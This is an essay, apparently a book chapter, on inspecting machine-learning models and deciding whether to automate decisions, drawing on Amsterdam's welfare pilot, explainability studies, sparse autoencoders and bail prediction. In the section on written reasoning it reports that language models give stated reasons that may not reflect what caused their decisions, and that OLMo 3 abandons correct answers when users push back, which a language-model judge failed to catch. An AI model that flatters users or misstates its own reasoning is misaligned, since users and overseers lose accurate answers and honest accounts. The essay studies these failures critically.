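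Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping the project was that it could not meet, with certainty, the condition that it prevent unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said the city could not "definitely" rule discrimination out. His team wanted about another year of testing, but no pilot of this size could have provided certainty. The caseworkers could not have met the condition either, since the city's analysis had found them biased.

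The decision rested on a weak finding and a very strict standard of proof that came from the dispute about values. The city's strictness is understandable. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system, and the scandal brought the government down in 2021. Groot Wassink later told the council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to object. A city with the same results but a different history could reasonably have granted the extra year.

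Unlike Amazon or the West Midlands team, Amsterdam seems to have given up on automating the task as well as on its model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said of using AI to evaluate applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore," but conceded that it might simply be too early. The inspection had shown faults in the threshold and the training data, a possible bias, and a choice that many people did not think the welfare department should be making. It had not shown that every model would fail at the job.

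### When the people who label the data disagree

Subjective labels would also have limited what another year of testing could show. If investigators disagree about which applications are worth investigating, the number of wrong flags depends on whom the city asks. Some of this disagreement is noise, such as a tired investigator overlooking a bank statement, but some is principled, as when one investigator thinks an undeclared gift from a relative is trivial and another thinks it matters. Collecting more labels will average out the noise, but it will only measure the principled disagreement more precisely, not settle it.

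Giving people the same files twice would show how often recruiters reverse themselves, and it can also separate noise from principled disagreement. Reversals are noise, but if people give the same answers both times and still disagree with each other, they hold different stable opinions.

Suppose each investigator has a stable opinion about every case but records the opposite 10% of the time. An investigator's two answers about a case will then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18% of the time. If all investigators shared the same opinions, two of them would also differ 18% of the time. Suppose they actually differ 34% of the time, and let d be the share of comparisons in which their stable opinions conflict. When opinions conflict, the recorded answers differ unless exactly one person slips, which is 82% of the time. So:

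0.34 = 0.18 × (1 − d) + 0.82 × d

This gives d = 0.25. The investigators really disagree in a quarter of comparisons, and filling in the forms more carefully would not change that.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They estimated how consistent the labellers were, separated stable opinions from noise, and compared each prediction with individuals' opinions instead of the majority's. A model that detects toxic online comments had an AUC of 0.95 when the majority view was treated as the truth, but 0.73 when measured this way.

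A stable disagreement may come from one investigator misunderstanding a rule or using an older version, rather than from different values. Showing both people the same evidence and the same rule, and asking for their reasons, will often reveal this. If they then agree, the city needed better instructions. If they still disagree, and their reasons concern what people owe each other or how much intrusion is acceptable, labelling cannot resolve the dispute. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are neutral, since caseworkers who are all a little more suspicious of the same group will label consistently but unfairly.

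Developers can respond by making the choice of labellers explicit. In *Jury Learning* (2022), another team led by Gordon modelled each labeller separately and let the developer decide which kinds of people, in what proportions, would determine the prediction. When practitioners chose diverse juries, 14% of the predictions changed. The method does not determine who should be on the jury. For Smart Check, a jury of fraud investigators and a jury of benefit recipients would probably have produced different models, and someone would have had to choose between them.

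### Who should make these choices

One position is that choices like these belong to people whom the public can question and remove. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of Amsterdam's city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, after the city had worked on it for years. IJmker praised the care that city staff had taken but thought their protocols had obscured larger political questions, such as what profiling is justified and what counts as bias. She called these "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Consultation does not necessarily help if the main decision has already been made. The Participation Council could get variables removed but could not stop the project. People on benefits may also want more than a complaints procedure. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit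 recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The opposing view is that officials were already making these choices and a model only makes them visible. Each caseworker has some threshold for suspicion, but nobody has written it down, and it may vary from day to day. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals only because it needed something to compare the model with. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to the old process "a bit like no decision", since that process is biased as well. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

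Both positions can be right, because IJmker is concerned with who makes the choice and Berkers with whether anyone can see it. Voters choose neither the data team nor the caseworker, but anyone who reads the documentation can see the data team's threshold, while the caseworker's is invisible. An elected council could in principle make the choice itself by voting on what warrants an investigation, how many needless investigations it will accept for each error found, and which groups must bear equal burdens. Much of the objection to a model would then disappear, because the model would be carrying out a public decision.

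Having councillors vote on the model's numbers raises two serious difficulties. The effects of those numbers are hard to foresee, as the 0.56 threshold shows, so councillors would need to see the results for real applicants before and after the vote. Some judgements are also hard to fix in advance. A caseworker who learns that an applicant has just left a violent partner can treat a missing address differently, even if no rule mentions it. A model with 15 inputs can't make that adjustment, and it will repeat the mistake in every similar case. The more a decision depends on such details, the stronger the case for leaving it to a person who can explain it to the applicant.

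The argument from visibility is also weaker if nobody acts on what becomes visible. After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested changing the task and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would still require choices about personal data and whom to contact first. But a person it wrongly selected might receive an unnecessary letter, whereas Smart Check could have led to a home visit from an investigator.

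## How often inspection misses a fault or raises a false alarm

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check partly because its pilot had found a bias that may have been due to chance. Like any test, an inspection can miss a fault and let a bad model through, or raise a false alarm about a usable model because a true pattern looked strange.

Precision and recall apply to inspections too. Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and an inspection catches 12 of them but also flags 16 of the 80 sound ones. Only 12 of the 28 models it flags (43%) rely on the shortcut, as do 8 of the 72 it clears (11%). Researchers rarely measure the real rates, which depend on the fault, the method and the person using it. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explaining models, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a study with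 people. Their keyword search may have missed some, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

### Faults that nobody suspects

To count misses and false alarms, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made some by tampering with training images. Their networks estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to every image in one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They then added the same tag, pattern or blur to images that a network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the tampered class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

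The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defined in advance, such as stripes.

When a hand X-ray carried the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks mostly highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the maps of sound networks, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted might have rejected either kind of network. When the X-ray had no tag, the maps could not reveal the fault, and an engineer who didn't already suspect it could easily miss it. Reliance on the blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

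Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before, and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
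| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model, although heat maps and concept scores made them less keen on it. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. But among people who saw no explanation, the warning lowered ratings of the sound model but not of the faulty one.

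These results are from 2022, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* countered that same year that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Later work still finds that discovering a shortcut is harder than removing it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not, but most of the methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut. An automated tool that finds such images by grouping similar heat maps worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or exceptions to it were very rare.

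Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, though clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved. A reviewer could therefore fail to recognise a shortcut even when a heat map highlights exactly the right region.

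### What people do with explanations

Professionals miss faults too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built in six common problems. Participants used either an additive model, like the later pneumonia model, or SHAP, a popular post hoc method that scores each input's contribution to a prediction. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing.

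Ten of the 11 participants realised that a model based on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve it. Neither answer required a close reading of the charts. The other four problems were in the data, and participants caught them only 11 times out of a possible 44. For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. One participant was not sure what caused the spike, but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

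Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them scrambled explanations, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it significantly less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready. Users of the additive model read the charts more accurately than SHAP users did and were more sceptical of the scrambled ones.

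Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

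In the first two experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and in the fourth when a message pointed out the strange layout. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

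That problem affects people who use a model's predictions more than people who inspect the model beforehand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights and working out where it would fail. A developer with a transparent model can look for failures in the same way before anyone relies on it.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results about users from a small experiment. The researchers deliberately trained a transparent model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. After practising on 16 cases with feedback, 42 participants predicted rentals with an average error of 99, compared with the model's 121. They also identified the model's weak spots from six options 33%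 of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But all the participants saw the model's curves and knew that it was flawed, so the experiment cannot show how much the curves helped. They could also have recognised the wind error without the curves, because people know that fewer cyclists go out in strong winds.

Accurate information can hide a fault as well. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Some participants saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. Others also saw the model's accuracy of 93.7%, but were not told that predicting success for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. A third group also saw charts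 of the candidate's grades and other details that the model did not use.

The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two groups. Twelve of the 28 people in the group with the least information noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. The researchers had chosen true facts that would mislead and left out measures that would have exposed the model, so the result is not evidence against explanations in general. Buyers still have good reason to be wary of a vendor's dashboard. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people given uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people given none.

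### Splitting a network into features

Heat maps show which part of an image matters, but not which concept the network has found there. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to supply the concepts. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. One number often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many numbers, so reading them one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list z as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

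f = TopK(Wz + b)

ẑ = Vf + c

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to bring ẑ as close to z as possible. Because so few entries can be active at once, it is often efficient for each entry to represent one recurring pattern, called a feature. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and describes what they have in common.

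In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of this method to a network that finds five conditions in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart. They trained 100 instances of it with 15,000 features each, which gave 1.5 million features. They kept about 5,000 that responded to similar images, were neither too rare nor too common, and seemed clinically relevant. These include 400 features for medical devices and 500 for image artefacts, the two categories where a shortcut is most likely to appear. A transparent linear model then predicts each condition from 20 to 50 features.

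This is less transparent than it sounds. Tang and colleagues had not yet named the patterns or asked radiologists to check the explanations, and the linear model's weights explain the linear model, not the original network. A more serious problem is that the patterns come from radiologists' written reports as well as the images, and the diagnoses used for training came from the same reports. A pattern could therefore predict a condition because a radiologist had already written it down.

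*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether features can reveal a fault, using a known shortcut, the tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a tube and nobody else did. The researchers took the 120 features that best separated the two groups and asked a language model, which had no labels for the tubes, to score how likely each feature was to be something other than evidence of the disease. The model gave high scores to 38 features, including ones for tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

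These features covered nearly all of the difference between images with and without tubes. The researchers then trained the classifier not to rely on them. Before this repair, its accuracy was 33% in the group of patients where it did worst. Several repaired versions reached at least 56%, the figure for a classifier trained on balanced data.

However, tubes are a well-known shortcut that a language model could recognise from general knowledge, so this was not quite a search for an unknown fault. The researchers also used tube labels to choose the best settings for the repair, and each group in the test had only 25 patients.

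Other tests of sparse autoencoders have also had poor results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets to test how well different methods read information from a language model's activations. Adding sparse autoencoders to the standard methods brought no consistent benefit. Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for spotting spurious patterns and poor labels, but simpler methods did about as well.

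*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them and three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features. Inspection may therefore miss a shortcut that affects few patients, which is also the hardest kind to notice in an overall score. The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that retraining the same autoencoder with a different random seed preserves only about 30% of its features.

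*Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by arguing that they do poorly when the user already knows which concept to look for, but can discover concepts that nobody had thought of. The chest-tube result fits this view, and discovery is the use an inspector most needs. Kantamneni and colleagues' results count somewhat against the view, because simpler methods could find unexpected problems too. Either way, a suspicious feature still needs testing, and a model may still be faulty when no feature on the list looks suspicious.

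A search for a specific concept can also miss it when it is present. Fel and colleagues removed information about the background from one layer of a network that classifies birds. A simple detector could then barely tell land from water (an AUC of 0.59), but a more flexible one could still tell them apart (above 0.98). Two layers later, the simple detector worked again. An inspector who had used only the simple detector on that one layer would have reported that the background information was gone.

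### Why written reasoning can mislead

A language model's explanation of its own decision may not show what caused the decision, although asking for one looks much easier than other forms of inspection. If an employer asks a model to score a résumé and give its reasons, the model produces the reasons as it does any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If the score comes first, the reasons cannot have caused it, and they may only be what people tend to write to justify such a score. If the reasons come first, they can affect the score, but so can anything else in the résumé, whether or not the reasons mention it. Training a model to give good answers and plausible reasons doesn't necessarily make the reasons complete.

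Measuring the gap requires comparing how often a detail changes decisions with how often the written reasons mention it. Suppose an employer adds an irrelevant line to 100 résumés and 20 decisions change, but the reasons mention the line in only four of those cases. Someone who read only the reasons would think the line had mattered four times. The employer should also run the unchanged résumés twice. If 15 decisions change anyway, most of the 20 changes are probably due to instability.

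Asking a second language model to read the first one's output does not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues note that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the score depends on it. They also describe OLMo 3, a language model that was trained on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. A language model acting as judge found signs of excessive agreement with users in less than 1% of these data, and more often in the rejected replies. Yet a simple test showed that, after this training, OLMo 3 was much more likely to abandon its answer to a factual question when a user said it was wrong. This case concerns training data, not reasoning, but it is a reason not to treat harmless-looking text as proof of harmless behaviour.

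### Changing one detail

The test that exposed OLMo 3 needs no access to the model's internals and no trust in its explanations. The inspector changes one thing, keeps everything else the same and compares the outputs. If s is the model's score and each of n résumés xᵢ exists in versions A and B, the average effect of the detail is:

effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [s(xᵢ with A) − s(xᵢ with B)]

Such a test would have exposed the bar exam model immediately. Changing only the race in a Black man's profile switches the prediction from failure to success, while changing his grades has no effect. Two or three such changes would have revealed more than all the charts that Correll and colleagues showed their participants. Adebayo and colleagues used the same method to establish which of their networks were faulty before testing any explanations.

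The 2026 résumé studies also worked this way, varying names, order and wording. The order of the résumés turned out to matter much more than the names, but a recruiter who read the models' reasons would probably have looked for prejudice about names and not thought to check the order.

These tests can also miss bias or raise false alarms. The average effect of a detail can be close to zero when it helps some applicants and harms others, so the inspector should also count how many decisions change. A test of names cannot rule out discrimination through other details, such as the women's colleges that Amazon's models marked down. False alarms can occur when a change alters more than the inspector intended. Replacing one university with another may change what an employer can reasonably infer about the applicant's training, in which case a different score would not prove bias.

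The biggest limitation is that someone has to think of the detail. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to screen many candidates before editing any text. Suppose a classifier sorts complaints into urgent and routine, and the word "immediately" is more common in urgent ones. If the classifier labels 30% of routine complaints containing the word as urgent, compared with 10% of those without it, the classifier may be relying on the word. The difference could also come from other wording that often appears with "immediately", so the next step is to edit the word and see whether the prediction changes. Features from a sparse autoencoder or odd terms in a transparent model can also supply candidates, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia case.

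### The Sepsis Watch objection

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) argue that people expect too much from looking inside models, and that defining the problem and working with clinicians matter more. They developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network that warns of sepsis at Duke University's hospital. Doctors disagree about what counts as sepsis and do not fully understand why it develops, so it is unclear what a good explanation of a sepsis score would contain. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, but they need to know how reliable the tests are.

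The Sepsis Watch team spent its first year mostly on defining the problem and studying the hospital's data. Clinicians told them that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not from failure to detect sepsis, so much of the system tracks whether patients receive each step of their treatment. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 alerts a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a nurse telephones the doctor about every high-risk patient, which replaces the stream of pop-ups, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Precision at the chosen threshold was only 20%, so most of the high-risk warnings were false alarms. Examining the network could not have shown why treatment failed, how staff responded to alerts or how often the warnings were wrong.

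The objection is persuasive about where to start, but it does not make inspection unnecessary. Sendak and colleagues argue from one system they built. In their hospital's past records, it caught more cases of sepsis early than clinical scores and other models did. But a test on local records would not expose a pattern like the one for asthma, which holds until the hospital changes its care. Their clinicians did review the model's inputs and individual cases, which is a form of inspection and could catch such a problem. Doctors also still needed explanations, and nurses began reading a patient's full record before telephoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions.

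### From one model to the task

Most of these methods examine a single model, and a fault in one model is weak evidence that another will have it. A finding is evidence about the task itself when it concerns something every model would share, such as the records, the target or the instructions.

| Method | What it can establish about a model | What it can contribute about the task |
|---|---|---|
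| Post hoc explanations | Which inputs may matter | Suspicions about the data, which need a separate check |
| Reading a transparent model | Exactly how it calculates a score | Errors in the records, or outcomes that depend on treatment |
| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts that the network may use | Unexpected patterns that accompany the target |
| Written reasoning | Which reasons it produces | Gaps in the instructions, if repeated answers interpret them differently |
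| Changing one detail | Whether that detail affects the output | Little, unless separately built models react in the same way |
| Working with practitioners | Whether its output is useful to them | Whether the target is well defined and prediction is the real difficulty |

Even a fault in the data counts against automating the task only if better data cannot remove it. In the collapsed-lung experiment, the features showed that tubes and disease always appeared together, which would mislead almost any model trained on those X-rays. The classifier trained on balanced data avoided that problem, but its accuracy in the worst group was 56%, little better than chance. X-rays without tubes may contain too little information, or about a thousand training images and a simple linear classifier may not have been enough. Researchers would have to train several kinds of model on much larger balanced collections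 to see whether they all stop improving at the same accuracy.

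## Turning a finding into a decision not to automate

An organisation can finish an inspection with a convincing list of faults and still not know whether to abandon automation. It has to decide how well a model must perform, find the cause of the faults, compare the model with current practice, and consider automating a smaller part of the task. It also has to name someone who can end the project and record what would justify restarting it.

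### Setting a pass mark before training

The researchers who tested models for English children's services chose their pass mark before they saw any results. The natural basis for a pass mark is how well staff already make the decision. Suppose 30% of the cases that caseworkers flag turn out to need help. A team could require the model to beat 30% while flagging the same number of cases, because a model can usually raise that percentage just by flagging fewer.

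The team should also set the size of the test. If the model flags 200 test cases and is right about 36% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 43%, so the model may be no better than the caseworkers. With 1,000 flags and the same accuracy, the interval narrows to between 33% and 39%.

Trying more models also raises the chance that a useless one will pass. If each useless model has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Scoring the chosen model on separate cases, as in the large search of the Fragile Families data, removes most of this problem. A team that changes the question halfway, as the West Midlands violence team did, needs to set a new pass mark before it looks at the new scores. A mark that no model could meet, such as Amsterdam's demand for certainty that Smart Check would not discriminate,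 guarantees failure before the test begins.

If the model fails, it makes sense to start with the quickest checks for the fault. Comparing the model with a simple baseline may take an afternoon, while collecting data from a new site may take a year. Who has to act depends on the fault, because engineers can replace a model, but only the people who run a service can change what data it records.

### The bail study

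A model with obvious faults may still be better than the people it would replace. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and simulated what would have happened if the model had made these decisions.

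In the simulation, the city could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Such gains were also possible in the simulation while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model considered riskiest, and 56% of those released then missed a court date.

"Crime" here mostly means a missed court date, which was the main outcome because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers also reported reductions in other outcomes, including violent crime, but someone who reads only the headline figures could easily misunderstand what the model predicted.

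A bigger difficulty is that when a judge jails someone whom the model would release, nobody can know whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that no database contains. If so, jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with the same records, and the model will underestimate the danger of releasing them.

The researchers partly avoided this problem by using differences between judges. In New York, the judge a defendant gets depends largely on the calendar, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. The model then chooses 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, 800 people remain free and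 90 of them miss court, compared with 112 of the 800 the strict judge released. No outcomes have to be guessed, because the lenient judge released all 900.

This method can only test a model that jails more people than the lenient judges do, so it cannot show what would happen if a court released people whom even those judges jail. For the main figures, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and then check how much the results depended on that assumption.

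The study was also a simulation. In practice, judges often override an algorithm's recommendation, so the real gains could be quite different. Judges may also care about more than one outcome. A judge might release someone with a fairly high risk of missing court because, if jailed, that person would lose a job or leave a child without a parent. Coston and colleagues use the term "omitted payoff bias" for the mistake of evaluating a model on one goal when the decision serves several.

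Despite these doubts, the study makes it hard to treat judges' discretion as a safe default. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study, later wrote with a co-author that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Anyone who wants to leave bail to judges has to defend that record or propose a way to improve it without a model.

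### Two frameworks applied to bail

Researchers have proposed two more systematic ways to decide whether a prediction task is suitable for a model. Bail is a good test of both, because the model compares favourably with current practice.

Coston and colleagues offer teams a five-part set of questions. The team describes the decision, then asks whether the target measures what matters, whether the inputs have a plausible connection to the target, and whether the people in the data resemble those the model will score. Last, the team weighs any remaining problems against the expected benefits.

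One way to check a target is to see whether it predicts something related in a different set of records. The developers of the Allegheny child welfare tool did this with hospital data. Children the tool scored as likely to enter foster care were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later. This supports the target, because the child welfare agency does not decide who goes to hospital.

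For bail, the answers depend on what the court wants to predict. Courts themselves record who attended, so a missed court date is a fairly good target. New arrests are a much worse target because they also depend on whom the police watch. Both outcomes are visible only for defendants whom judges released, which can hide unfairness as well as error. Coston and colleagues cite research on police stops in New York in which a model could have equal error rates across groups among the people stopped but large gaps among all residents.

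A court that worked through these questions would probably reject a model that predicts re-arrest and continue cautiously with one that predicts missed court dates. The data never match the task perfectly, and Coston and colleagues say the central question is how large the mismatch is. But their framework sets no threshold for an acceptable mismatch, so the people answering must judge that themselves. Coston and colleagues describe their questions as a sketch that still needs work with practitioners, and say that good answers are not enough to justify using a model.

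Wang and colleagues start out much more sceptical. They object to predictive optimization, their term for making decisions about individuals based on predictions of their futures. Their objection applies to a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades. It does not apply to a college that trains a model to copy its admissions officers, because the model predicts no future outcome, or to a police force that forecasts crime by area, because the decisions are not about individuals.

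The table applies each of their seven flaws to a model that predicts missed court dates, and gives a reply that a defender of the model could make to each one.

| Flaw | Objection to the bail model | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A reminder might bring the same person to court without jail | Courts can try reminders first |
| The target differs from the real aim | Some people miss court by mistake, not because they have fled | Attendance records are still better than arrest records |
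| The training data do not match the people scored | Outcomes exist only for released defendants | Lenient judges' cases fill part of the gap |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Many people with high scores would have come to court | Judges have to predict the same thing, and did worse in the simulation |
| Performance differs between groups | Error rates will differ if base rates do | Judges' error rates may differ too |
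| People cannot contest the result | Defendants cannot argue with a complex formula | A short points rule would be easier to challenge |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can change their answers to a questionnaire | The model can use court records instead |

The first objection seems to me the hardest to answer.

Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real problem this simple. Bail comes close, since people in jail rarely miss court. But a court can also send reminders or set conditions, and predicting who will miss court does not show whom a reminder would help. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that the court's own action can change the outcome,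 since higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

Critics can also question the evidence for the seven flaws. Wang and colleagues looked for each flaw in eight systems and found some evidence in all 56 combinations, but in 34 of them the evidence was only partial or circumstantial. For one life insurance tool, this was true of all seven. They attribute these gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible, but missing evidence does not prove a flaw. They also chose systems with enough documentation to criticise.

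Another reply is that the alternatives have similar flaws. The sociologists Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that the rules agencies write by hand are often crude, and that nobody tests whether they work. Wang and colleagues answer that agencies could test them, and that a simple formula can often match a complex model. But they accept that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. Their position is therefore less absolute than its summary suggests, and the comparison with current practice is relevant again.

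Under both frameworks, courts should not treat re-arrest as if it were crime. The frameworks differ on what to do while the model of missed court dates is in doubt. A team using the validity questions could continue while it investigates. Wang and colleagues would require the court to answer every objection first, and would hold those answers to a high standard because jail is a severe burden and the defendant cannot choose another court. On the present evidence, testing reminders would be a sensible first step under either framework, since they could reduce missed court dates without jailing anyone.

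### Automating less of the task

There are several arrangements between full automation and none. *You Shall Not Pass! Where and Why Developers Draw The Line* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale. At successive levels, a person does everything, the AI suggests and the person acts, the AI acts only with approval, the AI acts unless a person vetoes it, and the AI acts alone. Most of the 448 Microsoft software developers surveyed accepted AI that produced work under their oversight. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf.

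An organisation can also divide the cases, giving the easy ones to a model and the hard ones to a person. The obvious rule is to pass on any case in which the model's confidence is low. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show why this is not always best. Their system has a classifier h, which makes predictions, and a rejector r, which decides who handles each case. If y is the recorded outcome and m is the expert's answer, the error rate of the whole system is:

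error = E[1[h(x) ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] × 1[r(x) = 1]]

The first term counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps (r = 0), and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes on (r = 1). To minimise the total, the system should pass on a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right:

max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

If the model has a 60% chance of being right about an X-ray and the radiologist has a 55% chance, the model should read it, despite its low confidence. If the model has an 85% chance on another X-ray and the radiologist has a 95% chance, the radiologist should read it, even though the model's confidence is fairly high.

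Mozannar and Sontag train the two parts together, so the model can concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult. MIT News' *An automated health care system that understands when to step in* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which the combination was 8% better at detecting an enlarged heart than either the model or the expert alone. But the experts in that experiment were simulated, and a real radiologist may get tired or start to trust the model too much.

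The method also has a theoretical gap. Minimising the number of errors directly is too hard for a computer, so developers train the system with a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising the substitute gives the best rule when the type of model is unrestricted. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this kind of substitute can fail when the type is restricted, even if that type includes a perfect solution. Later work has tried to close the gap and extended the method to several experts.

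Abstention is simpler because it doesn't require an available expert. One example is the proposal to make no prediction about defendants on whom retrained models disagree. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. A tumour may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may have features that malignant and benign tumours share. In both cases, "I don't know" is more useful to a doctor than a forced answer.

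Neither abstention nor deferral helps when the target is wrong. The hospital algorithm used medical costs as a proxy for illness. A very ill patient with low costs may not look unusual or ambiguous, so nothing would trigger an abstention. Deferral could make things worse, because it scores the expert against the same faulty record. Suppose a doctor recognises serious illness 90% of the time but matches the recorded cost category only 65% of the time, while the model matches it 75% of the time. The system will not send the case to the doctor, who is the one person likely to notice the mistake.

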